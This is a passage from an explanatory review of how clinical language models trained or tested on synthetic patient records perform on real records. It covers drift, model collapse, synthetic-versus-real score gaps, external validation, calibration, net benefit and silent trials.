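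The model also missed about 28% of the positive findings in the real reports. Kikuchi and colleagues accept this because they want to pair sentences with images to train other models, and a missed sentence only slightly reduces the training data. A diagnostic model that missed 28% of the findings would be much less useful.

Some errors show what the models had not learned from the synthetic reports. Qwen3 mistook ten background sentences for positive findings, and eight of them described the patient's status or past treatment. At one institution, several models returned answers that the software couldn't read. Every failed report that Kikuchi and colleagues identified there contained markers referring to attached images, which GPT-4.1 had probably never written in the synthetic reports.

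Average differences in length or mix don't predict which hospitals will be hardest. Qwen3 was most accurate, at 0.884, at the institution with the shortest reports, which averaged 135 characters and differed most in length from the synthetic data. It was least accurate, at 0.742, at an institution where reports averaged 254 characters.

### Patients who ramble

Researchers can also create a shift on purpose, varying the wording while keeping the list of diseases fixed. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, the original paper on the noisy descriptions mentioned in the first section, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) trained three models on clean descriptions only. They then tested the models on clean text and two noisier versions of it. The noisiest descriptions were 150 to 390 words long.

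| Test descriptions | BERT | ClinicalBERT | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

BERT was the most accurate model on clean text and the least accurate under heavy noise, so a developer who chose by the clean score would have picked the wrong model for patients who ramble. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 240 descriptions per noise level. If that was the size, the 1.2-point gap between the models on clean text comes from three descriptions, while BERT made 19 more errors than FLAN-T5 under heavy noise. ClinicalBERT's apparent improvement from medium to heavy noise would amount to six descriptions, which could easily be chance.

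A language model wrote the noise, so the noise was synthetic too. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis reports sensitive skin and dents in the nails. The noisiest version keeps both symptoms and adds "oh dear", lost trains of thought and a cat called Whiskers. Real patients also leave out symptoms, which this example doesn't test.

The added text also changes the medical findings. The patient now mentions hives, a high pollen count and the new cat, all of which suggest an allergy, but the reference diagnosis is still psoriasis. A model that answered "allergy" would be marked wrong, although the new text partly supports that answer. The drop to 79.2% therefore doesn't measure how much BERT's score would fall with real patients. The experiment does show that three models within 1.2 points of each other on clean text can differ by 8 points when the style changes.

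### Measuring the difference before labels exist

A hospital usually has plenty of its own letters but few with reliable labels. It could compare the words in those letters with those in the synthetic training records, and use the difference, or drift, to predict how much a model's score will fall. *Measuring the gap* (Cornelius and Rinaldi, 2026) tested this idea on de-identification, the task of finding names, dates, addresses and contact details in clinical notes so that software can remove them.

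They had five language models write short synthetic notes, trained separate models for each type of detail, and tested these on the synthetic notes and on other collections, including real clinical notes. The F1 scores after training on 20,000 synthetic notes were:

| Detail to find | Synthetic notes | Real clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 |
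| Dates | 0.945 | 0.430 |
| Names | 0.875 | 0.304 |

An answer counted as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words, so some of the errors may be partly correct answers. Even so, the two types of detail with the highest scores on synthetic notes had the lowest scores on real ones.

Cornelius and Rinaldi calculated 24 measures of drift for each pair of training and test collections and compared them with the loss in F1. The best predictor of the loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. This measure is zero when two collections use every word equally often and grows as their word frequencies diverge. Differences in punctuation and capital letters had little predictive value. In a further analysis, which compared different ways of making the synthetic training data and mixing them with other text, vocabulary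 overlap was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.78, so less overlap went with a larger loss.

Developers can therefore use drift as a warning before they have labels, and it may help them choose between several synthetic datasets, but they can't yet use it to predict the score. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the loss. The measures also mostly separated tests on a model's own kind of text from tests on another kind, a difference a developer would normally already know about. Cornelius and Rinaldi call for checks at other institutions and on other tasks.

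Drift measured without labels can also miss differences that matter for diagnosis, because it depends only on the texts, or p(x). Two hospitals could have nearly identical letters about fever and cough while most patients in one have influenza and most in the other have tuberculosis. The drift would be close to zero, but a model that was right in the first hospital would often be wrong in the second.

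### How rare findings disappear

Language models tend to write what is most common in their training text, and a widely used setting called top-p strengthens this tendency by excluding the least likely next words. Arihisa and colleagues, for example, ran two of their models with top-p at 0.95, which excludes the least likely words that together make up at most 5% of the total probability. If "fracture" is one of the excluded words at some point in a report, the model can't write it there.

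The loss of rare findings grows when each new model is trained on the previous model's reports. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 real reports mention a rib fracture, and that each model mentions rib fractures half as often as the text it was trained on. The fourth model would mention one in about three of every 5,000 reports. A finding can also disappear by chance. If it occurs on average once in 5,000 reports, there is a 37% probability that a set of 5,000 won't contain it, in which case the next model will have no example to learn from.

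He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, observed a loss of vocabulary and clinical findings in an experiment with 216,307 radiology reports. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only those new reports, and repeated this step until they had four generations. Each generation started from the same original model, so the losses must have come through the text. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. The main findings left were pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts.

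A larger model didn't solve the problem. He and colleagues used Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The vocabulary grew, but mainly with irrelevant words, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

The models nevertheless seemed to improve when tested on synthetic reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perfect score is 1. In an experiment with 5,000 reports per generation, the fourth model had a perplexity of 1.08 on synthetic reports and 211.5 on real ones. A held-out test set of its own generation's reports would have made it look nearly perfect.

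Four generations without any human correction is a worst case. Developers of diagnostic models usually train on text from one generator, which corresponds to the first step of this chain. But even that step loses medical terms. In a set of 790 clinical notes, the number of different terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first synthetic generation. Later steps are also becoming more plausible. According to figures cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of American hospitals were already using generative AI in clinical work in 2024, so some of the "real" notes that future generators are trained on will be AI-written.

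Including real reports in the training data slows the decline in model quality over generations. When a quarter of the training reports in each generation were real, the fourth model's perplexity on real reports was 8.19 instead of 211.5. Adding more synthetic reports did not help.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the diagnosis when they generate records. Requesting 500 fracture cases, for example, lets them control how often that label appears in the dataset. But those cases may not vary enough. If the generator always describes a fall, sharp pain and a swollen wrist, a model trained on its records may still miss an elderly patient whose only sign of a hip fracture is refusing to walk.

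## Scores on synthetic and real records compared

Researchers can measure how much the differences between synthetic and real records matter by scoring the same system on both. Kikuchi and colleagues did this with radiology reports, and every model's macro-F1 fell from above 0.92 on synthetic reports to below 0.80 on real ones. Other teams' results on other kinds of clinical text range from no loss to a loss of two thirds of the score.

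### Seven models on breast cancer reports

Pathologists in the United States describe breast tumours in reports that follow a standard checklist. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, had seven general language models, none of them fine-tuned, copy the contents of such reports into 229 possible fields, such as the procedure or the distance from the tumour to the edge of the removed tissue. The synthetic test had 864 cases, of which 445 contained a value for the field in question and 419 did not. For the real test, clinical experts recorded the correct values of 6,651 fields in 90 reports.

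The models were 93.8% to 99.0% accurate on the synthetic cases and extracted 61.8% to 87.7% of the recorded values from the real reports. Hart and Bergamaschi subtract the second figure from the first for each model and report a "reality gap" of 11.3 to 32.0 percentage points.

This subtraction compares two different measures. Accuracy on the synthetic test includes credit for leaving a field empty when the text has no value for it. The experts recorded only the fields that were present in the real reports, so the real figure is recall, which gives no credit for correct blanks. The paper also gives each model's recall on the synthetic cases, which allows a fairer comparison.

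| Model | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The correction narrows the gap by 1 to 4 points, so most of it remains. For every model, the share of values missed was roughly four to six times as high in real reports as in synthetic cases.

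Some of the remaining gap may come from the task rather than the wording. The synthetic examples in the paper are single lines that usually name the field, while in a real report the models first have to find the right passage. All 90 reports also came from one institution. The real test can't be used to measure how often the models filled in fields that should have been blank, because nobody recorded which fields those were.

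### Synthetic training and synthetic testing

The breast cancer study used synthetic cases only for testing, since none of the seven models had trained on them. Most studies of diagnostic language models use synthetic records for both training and testing, which makes it easy to confuse whether a model trained on synthetic records works well on real ones with whether a score on synthetic records predicts the score on real ones well. *Synthetic Data* (2022), an overview of the field, treats these questions as separate directions of research. The answers can differ, because a model may learn a lot from artificial text even if a test made of the same text greatly overstates or understates what it learned.

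A small study of Romanian colonoscopy reports scores real and synthetic records separately. In *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise*, Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that marks items such as lesions, their location and their size: one on 100 real reports, one on 100 reports written by GPT-4o, and one on an equal mixture. They tested the models on 20 new real reports and 20 new synthetic ones. An answer counted only if the model marked exactly the right words.

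| Training reports | F1, real test | F1, synthetic test | F1, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.898 | 0.469 | 0.698 |
| Synthetic | 0.333 | 0.992 | 0.640 |
| Mixed | 0.895 | 0.992 | 0.942 |

Each program trained on only one kind of report, synthetic or real, did badly on the other. The program trained on synthetic reports made three errors in 192 items on synthetic test reports, for an F1 score of 0.992. On real reports, it found 73 of 207 items and wrongly marked 159 passages. A developer who tested it only on synthetic reports would not have seen this drop.

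In Ioanovici and colleagues' study, models trained on a mix of real and synthetic reports scored almost the same F1 on real reports as models trained only on real ones (0.895 and 0.898). On real reports, mixed training raised F1 for locations in the colon from 0.68 to 0.92 but lowered it by 3 to 6 points for diagnoses, interventions and the appearance of lesions. Ioanovici and colleagues conclude that mixed training is best, and it did score highest on the combined test, but half of that test is synthetic and hospitals need models that read real reports.

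### Seizure frequency in clinic letters

Synthetic training did much better in a larger study in London. Neurologists need to know how often a patient with epilepsy has seizures, which is usually recorded in clinic letters in phrases such as "seizure free for 6 months". Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 15,099 letters with known seizure frequencies, at a cost of about £300. They fine-tuned seven open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on synthetic letters, real letters from King's College Hospital or both.

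The table gives two of the models' micro-F1 scores for sorting letters into four groups: frequent seizures, infrequent seizures, no seizures and unknown. Senior epilepsy specialists had double-checked the labels of the 300 real test letters.

| Training letters | Qwen2.5-14B, 300 real | Qwen2.5-14B, 1,166 synthetic | MedGemma-4B, 300 real | MedGemma-4B, 1,166 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,548 synthetic | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.770 |
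| 1,481 real | 0.811 | 0.666 | 0.817 | 0.543 |
| 1,481 real and 1,797 synthetic | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.833 | 0.832 |

On real letters, the source of the training data made almost no difference. With 15,000 synthetic training letters, scores rose to 0.847 for Qwen and 0.858 for MedGemma, while the best versions trained only on real letters reached 0.831 and 0.830. Synthetic training had a larger lead on a subset of 150 real letters with a more even mix of answers, where MedGemma scored 0.840 after training on 15,000 synthetic letters and at most 0.730 after training on real ones.

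The scores are not quite comparable, because the training labels differed as well as the letters. The models trained only on synthetic letters also learned to write out their reasoning, quote the evidence and give a structured answer such as "4 to 5 per month", while the real letters were labelled only with the number of seizures per month. When MedGemma was trained on 1,797 synthetic letters to give just this number, it scored 0.743 on the real test, compared with 0.817 for the version trained on real letters to give the same format. The advantage of the synthetic letters therefore seems to come from their richer labels, which a generator can produce more easily than a busy neurologist.

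The synthetic letters were also based partly on the hospital's own. GPT-5 wrote each one by revising one of ten base letters, which the team had made by removing details that could identify a patient from real King's letters. The score might be lower at a hospital with a different house style.

Synthetic records can be useful for training even when doctors can tell them from real ones. Two neurologists who read 60 letters without knowing their origin correctly identified 98% and 88% of them as real or synthetic, and complained of an American, insurance-oriented style and unusually detailed examinations. Models trained on the synthetic letters still learned the task. Two gastroenterologists judged GPT-4o's colonoscopy reports viable, but training on those alone gave an F1 of 0.333 on real text. The two projects differ in many other ways, including the number of training texts and the kind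 of model. Ioanovici and colleagues trained an older network from scratch, while Gan and colleagues started from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

### Further cases where synthetic training worked

Small models can also learn from synthetic questions about real notes. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write about 634,000 question-and-answer pairs on hospital discharge summaries. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these pairs. Training a small model on data generated by a large one is called distillation.

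One of the real tests applied 23 questions about eligibility for a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to 100 discharge summaries, with answers from human annotators. Woo and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.0% before fine-tuning and 93.5% after, while the 70-billion-parameter model that had written the questions averaged 88.7%. Fine-tuning on the full range of questions also improved the small model on the 2018 i2b2 challenge, a public test of matching patients to trials that uses records from other hospitals, but the larger model still scored higher. All the notes were real, so the study supports the use of synthetic labels more directly than the use of synthetic records.

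*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compares two models that find identifying details in Dutch notes, one trained only on synthetic text and the other on hospital notes. On real hospital notes, the synthetic-trained model found 96.1% of the main identifying details and the hospital-trained model 98.9%. On primary care notes, which were new to both, the synthetic-trained model found 90.3% and the hospital-trained model 87.0%. The synthetic-trained model was worse at naming the type of detail it had found. On a similar task, Cornelius and Rinaldi's synthetic-trained models had F1 scores as low as 0.03 on real notes. Their stricter scoring explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it. How well synthetic training works evidently depends a good deal on how the developers generate the text.

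The comparison between synthetic and real records can differ between two tasks in the same project. In *Synthetically Generated Data Are Useful for Clinical Tasks*, Nestor, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 artificial cancer records with a model trained on data from 1,949 patients in British Columbia. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. For survival beyond a year, the AUROC was 0.61 with training on synthetic records and 0.73 with training on real ones. For progression after the first treatment, synthetic training was slightly better, at 0.65 against 0.61, although 0.65 is still weak.

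Outside medicine, *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) describes classifiers that sort social-service notes by the client's main need. Classifiers trained on synthetic notes had a macro-F1 of 0.438 on real notes, compared with 0.528 for those trained on real notes. A program had assigned most of the real labels, but the ratio between the two scores was almost the same on 250 notes that a person labelled.

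### What synthetic records add to real ones

Developers who have some real records can add synthetic ones to them. The gain seems to depend mainly on how scarce the real examples are.

Cox and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the type of operation from notes on cleft lip and palate surgery, and tested them only on real notes. Adding synthetic notes from GPT-4o to the full training set made no important difference. AUROC for cleft lip repair, for example, went from 0.981 to 0.977. The team then discarded 95% of the real notes on the operation being classified, which left about three or four for cleft lip. Adding synthetic notes raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.929, a gain well within the variation between repeated runs.

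Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit for rare diagnosis codes. In their main experiment, they trained and tested on the same kind of note, because differences in style would have confounded a test across kinds. Rephrasing hurt diagnosis coding but not the prediction of death. When a language model rephrased its own output five times, predictions of readmission stayed stable while diagnosis coding kept getting worse. Both results suggest that a synthetic record can preserve how ill a patient is while losing the details of what is wrong, which a diagnostic model depends on.

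In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues added rephrased notes to the original training notes and tested on originals. Micro-F1 over all codes rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. For the 391 codes that occurred just ten times in the data, it nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104. A model with an F1 score of 0.10 still gets most of these diagnoses wrong.

*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Llama model to assign procedure codes to real hospital notes. Fine-tuning on 100 real examples gave a micro-F1 of 0.048, no better than the model without fine-tuning, and adding synthetic notes raised it to 0.098. Mixed training was the best option tested, but none of the options was usable.

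Filtering out faulty synthetic records may improve results on real records less than one would hope. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) concerns generated lung cancer records that give the tumour's size and its spread to lymph nodes and distant organs. These values determine the stage of the disease, so a record that reports distant spread without stage IV contradicts itself. In an unfiltered set of 512 records, 20.1% had contradictions of this sort and 29.9% failed a check of their required fields. Automatic checks rejected about a third of the records in a matching set, but training on the filtered records did not produce a corresponding improvement on 737 real lung cancer notes. Most of the faulty records came from one of the three generators, so such checks may matter more for some generators than for others.

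### Do synthetic tests rank models correctly?

A synthetic score that is far too high could still help a developer choose between models, if the models that do better on synthetic records usually do better on real ones. The breast cancer study supports this, since its seven models ranked in the same order on both tests. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 5,040. But recall varied by less than 8 points on synthetic cases and by 26 points on real reports, so a developer who saw only the synthetic scores might have thought the choice of model unimportant.

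The other studies are less reassuring. On the synthetic colonoscopy test, the program that scored an F1 of 0.333 on real reports beat the one that scored 0.898 on them.

Something similar happened with the seizure letters. For each of seven base models, Gan and colleagues trained two versions on real letters only, one to give a number and one to name the group. These two versions scored lowest on the synthetic test for every base model. On the 300 real letters, the version that named the group came first for three base models and was within 1.5 points of the best for the other four. It scored poorly on the synthetic test partly because the mix of answers was different, with 54% of the real letters and 27% of the synthetic ones in the "unknown" group.

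In both studies, the competing models had trained on different sources, and models familiar with the generator have an advantage on a synthetic test. Hart and Bergamaschi avoided this problem because none of their models had trained on the synthetic cases.

Woo and colleagues found partial agreement between synthetic and real records. They scored their models on 1,000 of the synthetic questions, after people had checked the answers. The eight models with either the full range of fine-tuning or none ranked in a similar order on these questions and on the apixaban questions (rank correlation 0.86, where 1 means identical order). But the fine-tuned small model beat its teacher on the synthetic questions, 89.1% to 76.1%, and scored lower than it on i2b2. A version trained on questions without explanations or quoted evidence also beat the model without fine-tuning on the synthetic questions, 83.0%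 to 68.4%, but did worse than it on i2b2.

Much of the fine-tuned model's lead over the teacher came from questions that the note did not answer, where the right response was to say so. The generator produced some of these questions in predictable patterns. Of 42,498 synthetic test questions, 997 asked about body mass index, and 98.7% of those had no answer in the note. A model could learn to reply "not available" to such questions without reading the note. On yes/no questions that the note did answer, the teacher scored higher, 88.6% to 84.7%. Woo and colleagues observe that strong results were much easier to get on synthetic questions than on tests written by people.

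Papers on diagnosis most often compare models trained on data from the same generator. The seizure study can be used to check whether synthetic tests rank such models in the same order as real records, since all seven of its base models trained on the same 1,548 synthetic letters. Their ranking on the synthetic test was almost unrelated to their ranking on real letters, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. However, their scores on real letters all lie between 0.802 and 0.828, and the margin of error with 300 letters is about 4 points, so the models may not truly differ in performance on real letters.

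*Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) reports that noise affects rank correlations most among models close to the best score, where the order matters least. Easy tests produce many near-ties. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), which compares generated tests with human-written ones outside medicine, reports an odd order of models, with a rank correlation of 0.753, on a generated test that was too easy. A synthetic test on which four diagnostic models all score above 0.97 is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them, though it may still be good enough to rule out a model that scores 0.60.

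### Direct comparisons for diagnosis

Nearly all of this evidence is about extraction and classification. A tumour's size or a seizure frequency is written in the record, more or less clearly, whereas a diagnostic language model has to infer something that the record may not contain. Its score on synthetic records therefore also depends on how accurately the generator links diseases to symptoms, so one would expect a larger drop on real records for diagnosis. However, missing test results can make simulated patients harder to diagnose than real ones.

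No published study appears to fine-tune a language model on simulated patients such as those in DDXPlus and then score it on both held-out simulated patients and real ones. The nearest substitute is to compare results for general models from different papers. The simulated-patient scores in the table come from *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*. Two of the real-patient scores come from *Performance evaluation of large language models*, which used 154 patients with common acute diseases at a Chinese emergency department. The other two come from *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025), which used hospital records from China and the United States and counted how often the model's first-ranked diagnosis was right.

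| Model | Simulated DDXPlus patients | Real patients | Setting of the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 86.0% | Emergency department, China |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.2% | 90.0% | Emergency department, China |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.6% | 37% | Hospital records, China |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.5% | 23% | Hospital records, United States |

The real scores are within 6 points of the simulated ones for the emergency patients, but more than 55 points lower for the hospital records. The Chinese hospital records came from patients who had been in intensive care, had surgery or needed resuscitation. The tests also differ in the information the models received, the answers that counted as correct, and possibly the model versions. The table therefore can't separate the effect of simulated text from the effect of sicker patients and harder questions. It does show that no fixed discount converts a DDXPlus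 score into a score on real patients. None of these general models had trained on DDXPlus, so the table doesn't measure the advantage of fine-tuning on patients from the same generator as the test set.

A direct comparison would score one fine-tuned model on held-out DDXPlus records and on real patients with confirmed diagnoses from the same 49 diseases, using the same definition of a correct answer. For a baseline, it would also have to score a second model, trained on real records, on the same patients.

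## External tests on real records

External validation on real patients from another time, place or setting is needed to show how a model trained on DDXPlus would perform in a clinic. Testing it on more simulated patients cannot show this.

Testing a model on later patients from the same hospital (temporal validation) shows whether it still works when records change. In the American health system that Steinkamp and colleagues studied, the share of copied text rose so much between 2015 and 2020 that a model built on the earlier notes would have been used on rather different ones five years later. Temporal validation also helps with a problem specific to language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes that these models learn from vast amounts of public text, which puts the independence of test data in doubt. The records of someone who fell ill after training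 ended cannot have been in the training data.

Geographic validation tests a model on records from other hospitals, which use different templates, abbreviations and tests, and sometimes another language. A change of setting also alters who is ill and how badly. For example, a model built for emergency departments would be applied to much milder illness in general practice.

A model trained only on synthetic records may still reflect a particular hospital if those records were based on the hospital's own. Gan and colleagues based their synthetic seizure letters on letters from King's College Hospital and tested on real King's letters. Letters from another hospital would have been a stricter test.

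### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies, three of them about diagnosis. In two of the three, researchers fine-tuned models that combine a language model with an image reader to classify people from their brain scans as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal ageing. The models read images, not records, but the studies offer an unusually clear comparison between home data, from a research collection called ADNI, and outside data, from two others called NACC and OASIS.

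| Study and task | Home data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Nie, three groups (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.86 (NACC), 0.89 (OASIS) |
| Nie, Alzheimer's or normal (accuracy) | 0.99 | 0.91 (NACC), 0.95 (OASIS) |
| Chen, classification (accuracy) | 0.97 | 0.81 (OASIS) |
| Chen, predicting a cognitive test score (R²) | 0.90 | 0.25 (OASIS) |

On the three-group task, Nie's model was wrong about 6% of the time on ADNI and 14% of the time on NACC. Part of that drop in accuracy may not be real, because the team used the ADNI test set to choose the best version of the model, which inflates the ADNI score. Chen's 16-point drop may be an understatement, because OASIS had no patients with mild cognitive impairment and the model only had to tell Alzheimer's from normal. R², the share of the variation in the cognitive scores that the predictions account for, fell from nine tenths to a quarter.

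A system can also keep its average accuracy in a new hospital while its results for individual diseases change. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, built a diagnostic agent, a language model that requests examinations one at a time before it gives a diagnosis. After each practice case, the agent writes a short note on what it learned and consults these notes in later cases. Ren and colleagues had the agent write notes on practice cases from a Boston hospital, then tested it on other patients there and on 293 patients at the Chinese PLA General Hospital. Overall accuracy was similar in the two places, but in China it was lower for appendicitis and cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and higher for pancreatitis. The notes produced an average gain of 9.1% in Boston and 5% in China, so roughly half of the benefit carried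 over.

Tests like these are still rare for language models that read records. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which is about appendicitis in children, cites a systematic review that found external validation largely absent for language models applied to paediatric and surgical records.

### A protocol

A sound external test of a language model begins by fixing the prompt, the settings and the exact version. The version matters because a company can update a hosted model without notice. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, gave Google's MedLM two prompts that differed only slightly, in how they asked for the names of diagnoses. The model found 98.7% of the diagnoses that counted with one prompt and 92.9% with the other. The paper lists two dates for MedLM, ten months apart, so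 a change in the model may explain some of the gap. Either way, a hospital that tested one combination of prompt and version would know little about the other.

The researchers then take consecutive patients, including everyone who arrives in a set period and for whom doctors would use the model. Picking cases by hand tends to leave out people with sparse records, several illnesses or no clear diagnosis. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* follows much of this protocol. It enrolled eligible patients consecutively at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital from April 2025 to March 2026. Three intensive care doctors set the reference diagnoses without seeing any model's answers, and the analysts did not know which answers matched those diagnoses until the dataset was final. The study is retrospective and covers one hospital, so it can't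 show how well the results would hold elsewhere.

Researchers need to fix the sample size in advance, and rare diseases require a large one. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 patients who have the disease. If 2% of arrivals have it, the researchers need nearly 7,000 consecutive patients. They can recruit fewer by measuring specificity on consecutive patients and sensitivity on a separate collection of confirmed cases. The combined test group then no longer has the clinic's mix of diseases, so an F1 score calculated on it would not apply to the clinic.

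The researchers also fix the decision threshold before they see the results, because a threshold chosen afterwards can fit chance patterns in the test set. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that needs surgery. The clinicians agreed on a target of 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful, and the team set the threshold on earlier data to meet that target.

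The report should give sensitivity and specificity for each disease so that each clinic can calculate precision at its own prevalence. The precision of the pneumonia model in the earlier example falls from 0.82 to 0.27 if 2% of coughing patients have pneumonia instead of 20%.

Subgroup results need to be reported with the number of cases behind them. Kwong and colleagues report sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup where it could be measured, and take this as support for the model's safety. Sensitivity among girls was 100%, but the final test included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. A model that misses 39% of such cases would still find all six about one time in twenty, so this result does not rule out a dangerous model. Specificity was measured on more patients and varied more between subgroups, at 48% for swelling on the left side and 60% on the right.

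### Calibration and net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity describe a model's yes/no answers. If the model also gives probabilities, the test should check their calibration, meaning whether diseases occur as often as the probabilities imply. Suppose a model gives 300 patients a 10% probability of pneumonia and another 100 patients a 60% probability. These probabilities imply 30 + 60 = 90 cases. If 15 patients in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one have pneumonia, there are only 45 cases, and the true rates are 5% and 30%. The model still ranks the patients sensibly, so a ranking measure such as AUROC would not reveal the problem. But a doctor who gives antibiotics at a probability of 50% or higher would treat the whole smaller group, including 70 patients who don't have pneumonia. With accurate probabilities, the doctor would not have treated any of them based on the model's output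 alone and would probably have ordered X-rays.

A model trained on synthetic records is likely to be poorly calibrated, because the disease frequencies in those records directly affect the probabilities it assigns. When a model returns only the name of a disease, developers can ask it the same question many times and treat the share of each answer as a probability, but these shares may not be calibrated either.

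Net benefit measures whether acting on the model's answers does more good than simple alternatives, such as testing everybody. It counts the patients correctly identified and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much they matter:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient minus a weighted number of false positives per patient. The weight is t/(1 − t), where t is the probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Suppose 100 of 1,000 breathless patients have a pulmonary embolism, and a model finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 other patients. Its F1 score is 0.71. A doctor who would accept 49 needless scans to find one embolism acts at t = 2%, so each false alarm counts as 1/49 of an embolism found, and the model's net benefit is 0.080 − 0.045/49 = 0.079. Scanning all 1,000 patients has an F1 score of only 0.18 but a net benefit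 of 0.100 − 0.900/49 = 0.082. For a doctor who acts at 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.075 and that of scanning everyone is zero. Using the model is therefore slightly worse than scanning everyone for the first doctor and better for the second, though its F1 score is 0.71 in both cases.

### Running unseen on live patients

A retrospective test uses completed records, so the model may read a scan result that arrived after the doctor had to decide, or a note finished the next day. In a silent test, the frozen model runs on data from live patients while the doctors treating them see none of its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what a silent test can check beyond external validation, including whether inputs arrive reliably, whether missing data change in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

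Kwong and colleagues' kidney model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on a random fifth of the original images. In a silent trial on new patients from August to December 2020, it labelled every kidney as obstructed, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

The new patients were younger, and a different share of them had trouble on the right side, so the team adjusted the model for age and side. That raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on processed images saved as JPEG files, whereas the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets, the model reached 0.91 on a second group of silent-trial patients. Text records can cause similar failures. Image markers in one Japanese hospital's radiology reports made several of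 Kikuchi and colleagues' models return unreadable answers.

The F1 score would barely have changed when the model lost all ability to tell obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones in the silent trial, because obstruction was more common there. About 11% of the kidneys in the original data were obstructed. If the random test set had the same share, the model's F1 score on it was about 0.42. In the silent trial, 26% were obstructed, and a model that labels every kidney as obstructed would score 0.41.

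A silent test can also run long enough to show a gradual decline in a model's performance. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital over six months. The researchers stored each prediction where doctors couldn't see it and calculated accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 for each month.

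There is little agreement on how to conduct such tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review that found wide variation and no formal guidelines. Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. The researchers are preparing guidance and want silent trials to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes the method as useful but not yet standardised.

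### Who says what the patient had

Each of these tests compares the model's answer with a reference diagnosis. In real records, that diagnosis often comes from billing codes, which clerks and doctors assign for payment. The codes omit conditions that nobody billed for and include some that the patient didn't have.

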